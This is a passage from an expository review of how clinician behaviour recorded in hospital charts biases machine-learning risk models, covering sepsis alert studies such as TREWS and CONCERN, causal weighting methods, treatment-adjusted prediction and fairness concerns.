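| Lactate known to be above 2 | 82% | 12% | 65% | 12% |
| Died in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

No alert reached a clinician, yet the early group received antibiotics sooner and died less often. The difference in mortality remained after adjustment for age, other illnesses, organ failure and the lactate value, but disappeared after adjustment for whether anyone had measured lactate. A lactate result showed that clinicians were already investigating, which the usual measures of severity did not capture.

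Nemati and colleagues show convincingly that the TREWS comparison could mislead, but they do not show that it did. They built their groups around lactate, and the resulting imbalance was very large. In the TREWS study, 75% of patients with a quick confirmation had a lactate above 2, compared with 61% of the others. Bias through lactate testing may therefore have been much smaller there, although the published figures do not show how many patients in each group were tested. Two of the critics co-founded a company that works on sepsis prediction. Comparing clinicians who had TREWS with clinicians who did not could settle the dispute, but the study's design did not allow this. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but it was an observational cohort study.

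### A randomized trial of nurses' charting

CONCERN, the warning system that tracks how nurses keep records, has been tested in such a comparison. Its designers deliberately chose care-process signals. Rossetti and colleagues argue that a nurse's worry is a valid reason to intervene before the vital signs change, but that other staff rarely view the comments in which nurses express it.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) set out the plan for the trial in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. The model is a logistic regression that predicts a combined outcome of death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an emergency team call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Its inputs cover the past 12 hours and include the charting patterns and notes described earlier, as well as which as-needed drugs nurses gave and which scheduled drugs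 they withheld. The result appears as a colored icon in nurses' and doctors' patient lists and doesn't interrupt their work. The designers set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would have a red icon and 20% to 25% a yellow one. Clicking the icon opens a page with the reasons for the score and its course over 72 hours.

The researchers randomized hospital units, so that staff on one ward would either all have the icon or all lack it. The trial ran for a year in 74 units at four hospitals in two health systems, one in New York and one in Massachusetts. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) gives the numbers of encounters, 33,024 with CONCERN and 27,869 with usual care, and these results:

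| Outcome | Adjusted ratio, CONCERN to usual care | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.64 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Length of stay | 0.91 | 11.2% shorter |
| Sepsis | 0.93 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 1.25 | 24.9% higher risk |

(The ratio for length of stay implies a reduction of about 9%, so the two published figures for that outcome do not match.)

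According to NEJM Journal Watch, the unadjusted death rate was 0.55% on the CONCERN units and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. That is roughly 180 deaths compared with 265. In *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Lee, Cato and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.78 for the mortality ratio, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

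The effect is surprisingly large for this kind of system. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that response systems based on warning scores brought small and inconsistent improvements at best. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) sent alerts directly to a hospital's emergency response team. Stays were about a day shorter, but mortality and transfers to intensive care did not fall. The 36% figure comes from one trial, which should be repeated elsewhere before anyone relies on the result. The CONCERN team's current studies at other health systems will not do this because they are observational.

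A second widely quoted figure is that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents this as a trial result, but it comes from tests on past records. The protocol, written before the trial ended, already attributes a 42-hour lead to those tests. The comparison was with the Modified Early Warning Score, which is based on vital signs. The figure does not mean that CONCERN was 42 hours ahead of the nurses, since the model detects deterioration through what they do.

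### The signal and the attention

If CONCERN only repeats what a nurse already suspects, the most likely explanation for how it saves lives is that it informs other clinicians. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes how nurses struggle to justify a worry to colleagues when the vital signs still look normal. A red icon in the doctor's patient list gives the worry some official standing. For the surgical patient described earlier, an alert at 10:20 would give the nurse no new information, but it could bring the doctor to the bedside before 10:40.

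The trial cannot confirm this explanation, because the CONCERN units received more than a score. Their nurses and doctors had about half an hour of training, and the protocol provided for posters, pocket cards and tip sheets before and throughout the trial. The control units got none of these. Staff who hear for a year that deterioration is easy to miss may watch all their patients more closely, regardless of the icon's color. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group of units with the same training and icon but a score based on vital signs alone. The 2014 alerts did not reduce deaths, which suggests that extra attention is not always enough, but those alerts went to a different team in a different hospital.

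Transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter, although the protocol lists them among the bad outcomes that CONCERN was supposed to reduce. The increase may mean that staff moved patients in time to help them, which would fit the fall in mortality. But an unplanned transfer is also one of the events that the model predicts, so if a red icon leads a doctor to transfer a patient who would have recovered on the ward, the prediction still counts as correct. An AUROC measured on the CONCERN units during the trial would therefore be hard to trust, though the death rate is not distorted in this way.

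Two follow-up analyses by the same group are weaker than the trial. Lee, Cato and colleagues, in *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, looked only at 1,013 encounters with an unplanned transfer and found lower mortality and shorter stays among patients from CONCERN units. If those units transferred more patients, some of the extra patients were probably less sick, which would improve the average outcome even if intensive care helped nobody. The other analysis, summarized on Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page, covered 54 patients who later developed sepsis. Those transferred sooner after their score rose were less likely to die. Like the TREWS study, this analysis compared patients by how quickly staff responded, but it included far fewer patients.

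### Changes in charting and ordering after deployment

No published study seems to have measured the predicted loss of signal directly. Such a study would compare how well culture orders or extra vital signs predict deterioration before and after a hospital turns on its alerts. The existing evidence concerns an earlier step, whether new software changes what clinicians do and record.

*The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity* found that after one hospital introduced continuous monitoring of vital signs on its wards, nurses entered more unscheduled sets of vital signs in the record, and each set contained more measurements. A model like CONCERN treats unscheduled vital signs as evidence that a nurse is concerned, so on those wards it could have given higher scores simply because a new device made the readings easy to collect. A risk score might affect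 nurses differently than a monitor does.

In four British hospitals, by contrast, a digital charting system with a built-in warning score did not change how often staff recorded vital signs. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards switch to the new system at different times, so a general trend across the hospitals is less likely to have hidden a change. The researchers introduced no new workflow with the software. An alert that comes with instructions is more likely to alter the record. For example, SCREEN tested simple rule-based sepsis alerts on hospital wards, and the recommended responses included lactate tests and cultures, according to Critical Care Reviews. Staff who follow that advice add prompted orders to the record, as in the feedback loop described earlier.

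The antibiotic trials also provide indirect evidence. In the Thai trial, the alert moved the first dose into the first hour for about one in twelve sepsis patients. A model trained on older records would have learned a different relationship between early antibiotics and sepsis. The change may be too small to matter. The reported results also do not show whether uninfected patients received more antibiotics. If they did, that would weaken the signal further.

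CONCERN is the most vulnerable to changes in clinician behavior, because nearly all its inputs are nurses' actions. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason*, the Johns Hopkins nurse researcher observes that charting habits vary between units and even between nurses on one unit, and that nurses on a hectic shift may enter vital signs late. Gleason also suggests that the system may encourage nurses to show their worry through charting, which she sees as a possible advantage. This would help if nurses charted more only for patients who worried them, but the score would become less informative if they charted more for everyone to be safe.

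The benefit averaged over the trial's year suggests that any such change did not ruin the system quickly. However, the protocol allowed the researchers to update the model between phases, which could have compensated for a gradual loss. The trial's records could provide a better test. Units were randomly assigned to have the icon, so a difference in charting between the two groups would be good evidence that CONCERN, or the training that came with it, had changed how nurses document care. The publications that Columbia University lists for the project include studies of who opens the detailed display and how charting varies over a hospital stay, but not this comparison. One of the project's grants includes the effect on nursing practice among the things to evaluate.

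## Restricting inputs and predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

Developers of record-based models can choose which parts of a chart the model receives, although they can't edit the chart the way researchers edit an X-ray. Withholding traces of care is a remedy for alerts that come too late. Developers can also have the model estimate the outcome under a stated treatment, which is a remedy for predictions that past treatment has distorted.

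### Removing what clinicians did

To build a model that warns before anyone suspects sepsis, a developer chooses a proxy for recognition, such as the first culture, lactate or antibiotic order, and discards everything recorded after it. Patients who never have such an order also need a cut-off, and Yang and colleagues recommend setting the rule for it in advance, along with rules for routine screening orders and missing times. One option is to end the record of each patient without an order at the same hour of the stay as a comparable patient's record, so that its length does not reveal the label.

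The developer then removes the traces of care that remain before the cut-off. For the surgical patient, whose doctor ordered tests at 10:40, the result might look like this:

| Information | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age, type of operation | Yes | The record contains it for every patient |
| Vital signs from scheduled rounds | Yes | Nurses take them whether or not they are worried |
| Extra vital signs at 08:20 | Unclear | The values describe her body, but a worried nurse chose to take them |
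| Withheld blood-pressure tablet | No | It reflects the nurse's judgment |
| Lactate and culture orders | No | They are the recognition proxy |
| Lactate result at 11:50 | No | It exists only because of the order |

Finally, the developer trains a new model on the restricted data. Leaving the removed inputs blank in a model trained on full records would not work, because that model has learned to associate a missing order with lower risk. On the hypothetical ward, this error made the predicted risk at dawn far too low for every patient.

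Restriction usually lowers the measured accuracy. On the same ward, dropping the culture order and keeping the pulse lowers the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.65. The loss can be much smaller in real data. Removing the care-process inputs from Boulanger's intensive care system lowered the AUROC by only 0.007, and the Michigan comparison model, which used no orders, had nearly the same AUROC as ESM v1 before patients met the sepsis criteria. The measured loss also overstates the real loss for a hospital that wants early warnings, because at dawn the order-based model cannot rank patients, while the pulse is as informative as at any other time.

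### Suspicion in the vital signs

Yang and colleagues warn that removing orders is not enough, because clinicians also measure patients more often when they suspect a problem. Even if a developer deletes the count of measurements, many models use summaries that partly reflect it, such as the highest pulse in the past 12 hours. Suppose each reading of a stable patient's pulse has a 5% chance of exceeding 110, independently of the others. The chance that the highest reading exceeds 110 is 14% with three readings and 46% with twelve, although the patient is no sicker.

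Using only readings from scheduled rounds would remove most of this signal, but it would also discard the surgical patient's 08:20 readings, the first taken after she became ill. Those readings exist only because the nurse was worried, so no rule can keep their physiological information without also keeping evidence of that worry.

### A sepsis model for triage

Another way to avoid the problem is to predict so early that clinicians have had little chance to act. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, tried this for emergency patients at triage. Many inputs exist only after a clinician has suspected an illness, a problem they call "diagnostic suspicion bias." In their training data, 99% of the patients with sepsis had a lactate test at some point, compared with 49% of the others. A model that used only whether a patient had the test would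 therefore have an AUROC of about 0.75.

Prasad and colleagues are most concerned about what they call an awareness deadlock. A doctor who doesn't suspect sepsis orders no tests, the model treats the missing tests as a sign of low risk, and the low score reassures the doctor. They cite a published sepsis model with an AUROC of at least 0.93, whose developers replaced every missing value with −9,999 because this improved performance. Such a model can easily learn to associate an unordered lactate test with a healthy patient. The deadlock is plausible, but they present it as a theoretical risk and do not document a case.

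Their basic model used only age, sex and the first set of vital signs. Another version added whether the patient had a major chronic illness and the answers to three yes-or-no questions:

- Did anyone report fatigue or confusion?
- Had anyone documented concern about a bacterial infection before the patient arrived?
- Did the patient have both a local symptom, such as flank pain, and a general one, such as fever?

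| Model | AUROC, held-out patients | AUROC, later patients at four hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| qSOFA, a simple bedside score | 0.63 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Age, sex and vital signs | 0.77 | 0.74–0.79 |
| With chronic illness and the three questions | 0.83 | 0.78–0.83 |

The models perform respectably for ones that use no test results. But the question about earlier concern reintroduces clinical suspicion, since a clinic doctor who refers a patient for a possible infection has already recognized the danger. Reviewers also based their answers on the triage note and the emergency clinician's first account of the illness, and that clinician may have asked about fever because sepsis already seemed likely.

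The reported PPV is harder to apply because the researchers added many probable sepsis cases to the sample. At the lower of two thresholds, the model with the questions had an average sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 67% and a PPV of 52%. Only about 4% of the patients picked at random for the later tests had sepsis. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 9%. Prasad and colleagues suggest using the basic model to recommend a lactate test or another set of vital signs within the hour, which is sensible when most alerts are false.

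Restricting the inputs also leaves the label unchanged. The study used the Rhee criteria for sepsis, which require a blood culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis doctors never suspected are still labeled as not having it.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Restricting inputs also cannot correct for treatment that changes the outcome. The best-known example involves asthma, which any filter that removes orders would leave in because it is part of a patient's medical history.

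*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, in order to identify those whom doctors could safely treat at home. The data covered 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, with 46 inputs such as age, laboratory values and asthma.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method from a wider project that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average pneumonia patient. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made patients with asthma appear safe.

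Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients. Logistic regression had also learned to treat asthma as protective, but the team could see and change the weight on asthma. Nobody could tell what similar patterns a neural network contained. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on the 14,199 patients that displays the effect of each input as a curve. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

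Developers could delete asthma from the inputs, set its weight to zero or have an expert choose a positive weight. If they delete asthma and retrain the model, correlated inputs such as wheezing can take over part of the pattern. A zero weight treats asthma as harmless, which doctors don't believe. An expert's weight is a guess at the risk for patients with asthma who do not get intensive care, which is what the developers need to know.

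Hospital treatment may not explain all of the advantage seen in patients with asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the case, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. The advantage from seeking help sooner would remain even if hospitals gave them no special care.

The pneumonia data had other faults similar to those in newer records. The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. The 2015 model predicted a lower risk for patients without a blood urea value, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. The inputs were also the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, but doctors decide whether to admit a patient before most of that time has passed.

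### Estimating the risk without treatment

An invented example shows how treatment can reverse a ranking. Doctors treat 900 of 1,000 high-risk patients and none of 1,000 lower-risk patients.

| Group | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated | Observed risk | Risk without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 6.5% | 20% |
| Lower risk | – | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 10% | 10% |

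A model trained on the observed outcomes gives the high-risk group the lower score. It is accurate as long as doctors keep treating the same people. If they use the score to decide whom to treat, they will choose the wrong group.

*Inverse probability weighting* estimates the risk without treatment from the untreated patients alone. It gives each of them a weight of one divided by the probability that a patient with the same characteristics goes untreated. In the high-risk group that probability is 10%, so each untreated patient counts ten times, and the 20 deaths stand for 200 deaths among 1,000 people. For all 2,000 patients, the estimate is

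(1/n) Σ Yᵢ / P(A = 0 | Xᵢ) = (20 × 10 + 100 × 1) / 2,000 = 15%.

The sum covers only untreated patients (A = 0), Y is 1 if the patient died, and X is the patient's recorded characteristics. Without weights, the death rate among the untreated is 120 of 1,100, or 11%. This is too low an estimate for the whole population because few untreated patients are in the high-risk group.

The estimate depends on three assumptions:

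- *Exchangeability*: Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those whom doctors treated would have had the same risk without treatment as those whom they did not treat.
- *Positivity*: Every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. The pneumonia study failed this condition completely for its own purpose, because all 14,199 patients were in hospital. No weighting could extract the risk of treatment at home from those data.
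- *Consistency*: The outcome recorded for an untreated patient is the one that would follow from "no treatment" as the prediction defines it. The assumption fails if, for example, some of the 100 untreated patients received a different drug that also works.

Developers can check positivity by looking for groups in which doctors treated everyone. The data cannot show whether exchangeability holds.

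### When doctors treat sicker patients for unrecorded reasons

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 high-risk patients look very ill at the bedside, but nobody records this. Doctors treat nearly all of them.

| Bedside impression | Patients | Untreated | Deaths among untreated | Correct weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 600 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 240 |
| Less ill | 400 | 80 | 12 | 5 | 60 |

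The totals are the same as before, with 20 deaths among 100 untreated patients, so a developer with no record of the bedside impression would still calculate a risk of 20%. The true risk without treatment is 30% (300 of 1,000), so the estimate makes treatment look less necessary than it is.

Even if the missing information were available, the estimate would depend heavily on a few deaths. The eight deaths among very ill patients account for 240 of the 300 weighted deaths, so one more or one fewer death in that group would change the estimated risk by three percentage points.

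Care-process signals, such as an extra set of vital signs or an early lactate order, may partly reflect the doctor's bedside impression, which the chart otherwise lacks. A developer can use signals that came before the treatment decision to calculate the weights and still exclude them from the inputs to the final prediction. The correction will probably be incomplete, because these signals do not capture everything the doctor saw.

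### Four risks for one patient

Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide which risk to estimate. van Geloven and colleagues distinguish four ways to handle treatment that begins after the prediction, and illustrate them with 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis. The outcome is death within ten years, and the later treatment is a kidney transplant. These are the estimates for a 50-year-old on hemodialysis:

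| Question | Ten-year estimate |
|---|---|
| Will the patient die, with transplants as available as they were? | 43% |
| Will the patient die before getting a transplant? | 34% |
| Will the patient either die or get a transplant? | 95% |
| Would the patient die if nobody performed transplants? | 59–62% |

The first and last of these quantities correspond to the usual-care and untreated risks in the statin example. If T is the time of death and V the time of the transplant, the other two are

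P(T ≤ t, T < V | X) and P(min(T, V) ≤ t | X).

All four answers can be correct for the same person. The patient can learn what would happen if the treatment were unavailable only from the risk without transplants. The other three answers change if transplants become more common or surgeons choose recipients differently.

Developers often don't state this choice. In a review that van Geloven and colleagues cite, the developers of five of 16 models predicting death on dialysis gave no information about how they handled transplants. The developers of another five stopped following patients at the transplant without explaining what this meant for the predicted risk.

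The range of 59% to 62% comes from four estimation methods. Two used only age and type of dialysis, while the other two also weighted patients by later changes in other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. The similar results suggest that these three measurements made little difference, but they don't rule out other reasons for choosing a patient. Surgeons tend to prefer patients who are fit enough for an operation. If the records missed some of that fitness, the people left on dialysis were sicker than they appeared, and the true risk without transplants is below 59%. This error is in the opposite direction to the one in the invented example.

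### Treatment that starts later

Weighting patients once, at the start, does not account for statins they begin later, such as in year three. Keeping only the people who never start a statin tends to select those whose health stayed good. Adjusting for later cholesterol also fails, because it hides the part of the statin's benefit that comes from lowering cholesterol, and because nobody knows the later value when making the prediction.

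Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, adapt a method from causal inference. At each time point k, they estimate the probability of the treatment that the patient actually received in two ways. One estimate uses past treatment and the starting characteristics X₀, and the other also uses every measurement up to that time. The patient's weight is the product of the ratios:

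w = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | past treatment, X₀) / P(Aₖ | past treatment, X₀, …, Xₖ).

Suppose a man's cholesterol rises but he stays off statins. Among men with his starting characteristics, 60% stay off statins, but only 20% do after such a rise. He therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, to make up for similar men who began treatment. The developer then fits a regression, called the *marginal structural model*, to the weighted patients, using their starting characteristics and their treatment at every time point as inputs. Setting every treatment input to zero gives the risk without statins, and setting them all to one gives the risk with continuous use.

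In simulations with two time points, this approach was the only one of four that did not underestimate the untreated risk. The other three ignored treatment, excluded people already on it, or included only treatment at the start. In real data on statins, ignoring later treatment also produced significantly lower ten-year risk estimates. The simulated doctors chose treatment using only recorded information, so the simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often hospital records satisfy them.

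A developer can instead take an estimate of the treatment effect from randomized trials. In their commentary on treatment drop-in, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia call this approach pragmatic and promising. It avoids estimating the effect from doctors' unexplained choices, but it assumes that the drug works as well in everyday patients as in the trial. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease risk in New Zealand, adds that the approach treats the original model's prediction as the untreated risk. This may be wrong if patients in the model's training data started treatment later.

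The choice of method may matter little in some cases. The New Zealand study found that ordinary regression often agreed with the causal methods. *Accounting for time-dependent treatment use when developing a prognostic model* (2020) found only minimal differences in performance between approaches, although ignoring treatment is inferior in theory. A drug that moderately lowers risk and that few people start can't distort the predictions much, but the distortion can be far larger for an urgent, effective treatment that most patients in danger receive.

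### Predicting a patient's course under different treatments

Hospital treatment can change from hour to hour, and clinicians take measurements at irregular times. In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) designed a model for such data that predicts the future curve of a measurement, with a margin of uncertainty, under any stated sequence of treatments. During training, separate parts of the model describe when events occur, what values clinicians measure and which treatments they choose. Predictions use only the part for measured values, so they do not depend on clinicians continuing to make the same choices.

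The researchers simulated patients whose health marker changed over 24 hours, and predicted at hour 12 who would be in danger without further treatment. They trained an ordinary model and the counterfactual model on data from three treatment policies, A, B and C, then tested both on the same patients. Only policy C violated the method's assumptions.

| Policy in the training data | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, counterfactual model | Average change in risk score from policy A, ordinary model | Same change, counterfactual model |
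|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.853 | 0.872 | – | – |
| B | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.162 | 0.128 |

When the training data came from policy B instead of policy A, the ordinary model's risk score for the same patient changed by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only the doctors' behavior in the training data differed. The counterfactual model's scores barely changed. Under policy C, the counterfactual model lost most of this stability, and its ranking of patients agreed less with its ranking under policy A than the ordinary model's did. Its AUROC was still slightly higher than the ordinary model's.

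One assumption of the method is that, given the chart so far, the fact that someone took a measurement carries no information about its value. This fits hospital wards poorly. The nurse took the surgical patient's 08:20 readings because the patient was drowsy, so the fact that they were taken did carry information about their values. A model that predicts outcomes under a stated treatment can therefore still make errors because of how often vital signs are measured.

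Schulam and Saria also applied the method to creatinine levels in 428 intensive care patients, some of whom received dialysis. They could check predictions only for the treatment each patient received, so they couldn't test those for what would have happened if doctors had stopped dialysis early.

### Validating a prediction that nobody can observe

Keogh and van Geloven (2023) address this difficulty in *Prediction under interventions*. They cite a review in which none of 13 studies of such predictions had assessed how well the predictions performed. People who remain untreated are a selected group, so testing the model only on them can mislead.

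Their method follows each person in the validation data until they depart from the stated treatment. For a prediction without treatment, follow-up ends when treatment starts. The researchers weight the remaining patients based on their probability of still being untreated, given their recorded history so far, and then calculate calibration and ranking on the weighted data. They re-estimate the weights in the validation data because doctors there may have different treatment habits.

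In simulations, this method correctly identified both good and bad models. Testing only on the untreated patients made a correct model look miscalibrated and exaggerated its ability to rank patients. When the researchers deliberately violated the method's assumptions, the weighted results were also biased, but in 58 of 64 cases they were less biased than the simple comparison.

They also applied the method to 43,190 people on the US liver transplant waiting list. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

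| Prediction | Average predicted risk | Observed risk divided by predicted risk | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transplant | 54.1% | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Transplant now | 11.7% | 1.06 | 0.56 |

The c-index is the counterpart of the AUROC for outcomes that happen over time. The average predicted risks were close to the weighted observations. The model ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant but hardly better than chance by their risk after one. It could help identify who is in most danger while waiting, but it is of little use for predicting who will do best after the operation.

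Weighted validation depends on exchangeability as much as weighted training does. In the invented example, a model that predicts a 20% risk for the high-risk group would appear perfectly calibrated even though the true risk is 30%, because the validation would also fail to account for the unrecorded bedside impression. A randomized trial avoids this error, which is why the method that Chen, Sjoding and Wiens proposed in 2025 uses trial data. But Keogh and van Geloven note that trials may be small and short and may exclude many kinds of patients.

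Weighting for treatment also does not correct a label that depends on who received a diagnosis. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) addresses this problem with causal hidden Markov models, which represent the true disease as an unobserved state and the entries in the record as imperfect evidence of it.

### What "untreated" would mean for sepsis

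Predicting sepsis under a stated treatment is difficult. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient who gets no antibiotics cannot count as having sepsis, so the risk of "sepsis without antibiotics" is zero by definition. A developer would have to predict death or organ failure instead. Untreated patients are also scarce. Doctors in the Basel emergency department gave antibiotics within a day to about 90% of patients with a bacterial infection, and the rest were probably atypical.

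Keogh and van Geloven advise choosing treatment strategies that enough patients followed. For sepsis, a developer could compare antibiotics within an hour with antibiotics three hours later, which is also closer to the decision a doctor faces. Exchangeability would still be doubtful. Prasad and colleagues note that patients with vague symptoms tend to wait longer for antibiotics. A doctor who finds a patient gray and confused may also start antibiotics at once and record neither sign.

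## Whether clinician behavior is a legitimate input

A developer might leave culture orders and unscheduled vital signs out of a sepsis model so that its warnings do not depend on what staff already suspect. Some researchers think this discards the best information in the record. Others think such signals do not belong in a warning, and still others think whether to include them depends on who will use the prediction and when.

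### Knowledge that the measurements leave out

In their systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) explain that nurses often recognize deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. Rossetti and colleagues, who designed CONCERN, reason that a nurse who charts more than the hospital requires has probably noticed something important. In their view, "physiological values contain different information than documentation patterns," so a model limited to measured values misses what experienced staff know.

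Researchers tested CONCERN's risk levels in one statistical model with those of two vital-sign scores. Among patients with the same risk levels on the vital-sign scores, those with a red CONCERN score had bad outcomes at 6.7 times the rate of those with a green one. The corresponding figures for the two vital-sign scores were 1.7 and 1.6. But the outcomes included emergency team calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care, which worried staff initiate themselves. Some of the association may therefore exist because the same staff's worry affects both the CONCERN score and these outcomes.

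*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* avoids this problem by predicting only death and cardiac arrest. The study used 63,285 intensive care admissions from a database covering 208 US hospitals and compared the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which is based on vital signs, with counts of how often staff recorded observations.

| Inputs | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
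|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.67 | 24% | 12% |
| Counts of observations | 0.67 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% |

The combined model did best, but comparing it with MEWS alone overstates the value of the counts. MEWS is a fixed formula, whereas the researchers fitted new weights to its components in the combined model. They also took each survivor's data from 36 to 12 hours before discharge, when patients are recovering and need fewer checks. On an ordinary day, nobody knows which patients will leave soon, so the counts would probably separate patients less well.

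*Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that irregular measurement can be useful to someone who only wants an accurate prediction. Researchers who estimate a drug's effect usually treat it as a nuisance because it can bias the estimate. The review covers 36 papers on methods for using this information, and most of the methods add an input for whether a test exists or a summary such as the number of tests. *Multiple imputation with missing indicators as proxies for unmeasured variables* (Sperrin and Martin, 2020) also studies missing data as a possible stand-in for something nobody recorded, although its simulations concern causal effects.

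Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, show that the two sides may be estimating different quantities. If Y is the outcome, X the values that staff recorded and M the pattern of what they did and did not record, a model can estimate either

P(Y | X) or P(Y | X, M).

Suppose doctors want to predict severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. A badly injured patient may be unable to answer, so a missing answer is itself a sign of injury. A model can estimate the probability of injury with or without using that sign. When the two estimates differ, the one that uses it is more accurate as long as answers go missing for the same reasons as before. Catoire and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose between them according to how likely those reasons are to change.

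Of 678 accident patients in Bordeaux, 147 had severe injuries. Staff had not recorded whether the patient needed oxygen for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the others. The risk of severe injury was therefore 40% when this information was missing and 18% when it was present. The researchers had suggested that staff might skip the oxygen reading in patients who look well, but in their own data it was missing more often for the severely injured, so a developer can't safely guess what a missing value means.

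In the Bordeaux data, separate models for each pattern of missing values had an average squared error of 0.165, compared with 0.228 for a model that filled in the gaps and ignored the pattern. Giving every patient the average risk of 22% would produce an error of 0.170, so the separate models barely improved on having no model, and the model that ignored the pattern did worse than having none. The data show that gaps can be informative, but they are weak evidence that using them produces a good model.

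### Late warnings and changing habits

Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor and co-author of the Michigan study of ESM v1, told Michigan Engineering, "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis." A model that relies on clinicians' suspicion is likely to miss the same patients, which is the awareness deadlock that Prasad and colleagues described. Valley's co-author Donna Tjandra argues that testing a model on data recorded after clinicians suspect sepsis "does not align with what would aid clinicians in practice."

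A second objection is that clinicians' habits can change once a model is in use, as when doctors on the invented ward waited for an alert before ordering a culture. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) describes another cause, "the curse of knowing", in which doctors who learn that a test affects the predicted risk may order it for different reasons.

Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients, about a third of whom had the outcome. Doctors measured one predictor in about half of them, mostly those at higher risk. A model that used both the available measurements and whether each patient had been measured had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a model given the predictor's value for everyone. The first model did better because the doctors' choices also reflected a second risk factor that was not in the data.

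The advantage disappeared when the doctors changed their habits. When they measured a random half of the patients, the AUROC fell to 0.54. When they measured everyone, the AUROC was 0.66, but the model overestimated the average risk by 10 percentage points because it had learned that measured patients were at higher risk. An alternative that estimated the missing values kept an AUROC of 0.66 under random measurement. That figure is probably too high, because the method used the outcome to help estimate the missing values, and a new patient's outcome isn't known yet.

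Groenwold suggests that clinicians' habits may stay the same if the model runs inside the record software and clinicians don't know its inputs. This would give developers a reason to keep clinicians uninformed, which is hard to reconcile with explaining alerts to the people who must act on them, as CONCERN does by showing staff the reasons for each score.

*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (2024), citing earlier work by Sperrin and colleagues, notes that what staff measure often changes after a model is deployed. Standard practice makes this problem easy to miss, because developers usually choose the method that scores best on withheld data from the same source. The paper points out that this favors methods that use the pattern of missing values. Sisk and colleagues favor using such signals, but they also expect staff to measure a model's inputs far more often once it is in use,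 and they recommend regular revalidation and updating where needed.

Clinicians' habits also differ between hospitals. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that charting policies vary and that the data do not always show whether an expert or a beginner took an action. However, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* cites earlier work by the same group in which models of charting behavior performed well after training on many US hospitals. This result is encouraging, but a model trained on a mixture of hospitals could still fail at one with unusual charting rules.

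The third objection concerns fairness. People in poverty may be less able to travel to appointments, so their records may have more gaps, according to *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations. If doctors also test some groups less often than equally sick patients in other groups, a model that relies on test orders will give those groups lower scores.

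An ordinary audit might not detect this. Suppose two groups each have 100 people with the same infection and failing organs, and doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 80 people in one group and 50 in the other. An alert based on those orders would identify only those 80 and 50 people. But under Sepsis-3, only they count as cases, so the measured sensitivity is 100% in both groups. The harm in practice depends on how unequally doctors test equally sick patients, which is hard to measure because untested patients have no results.

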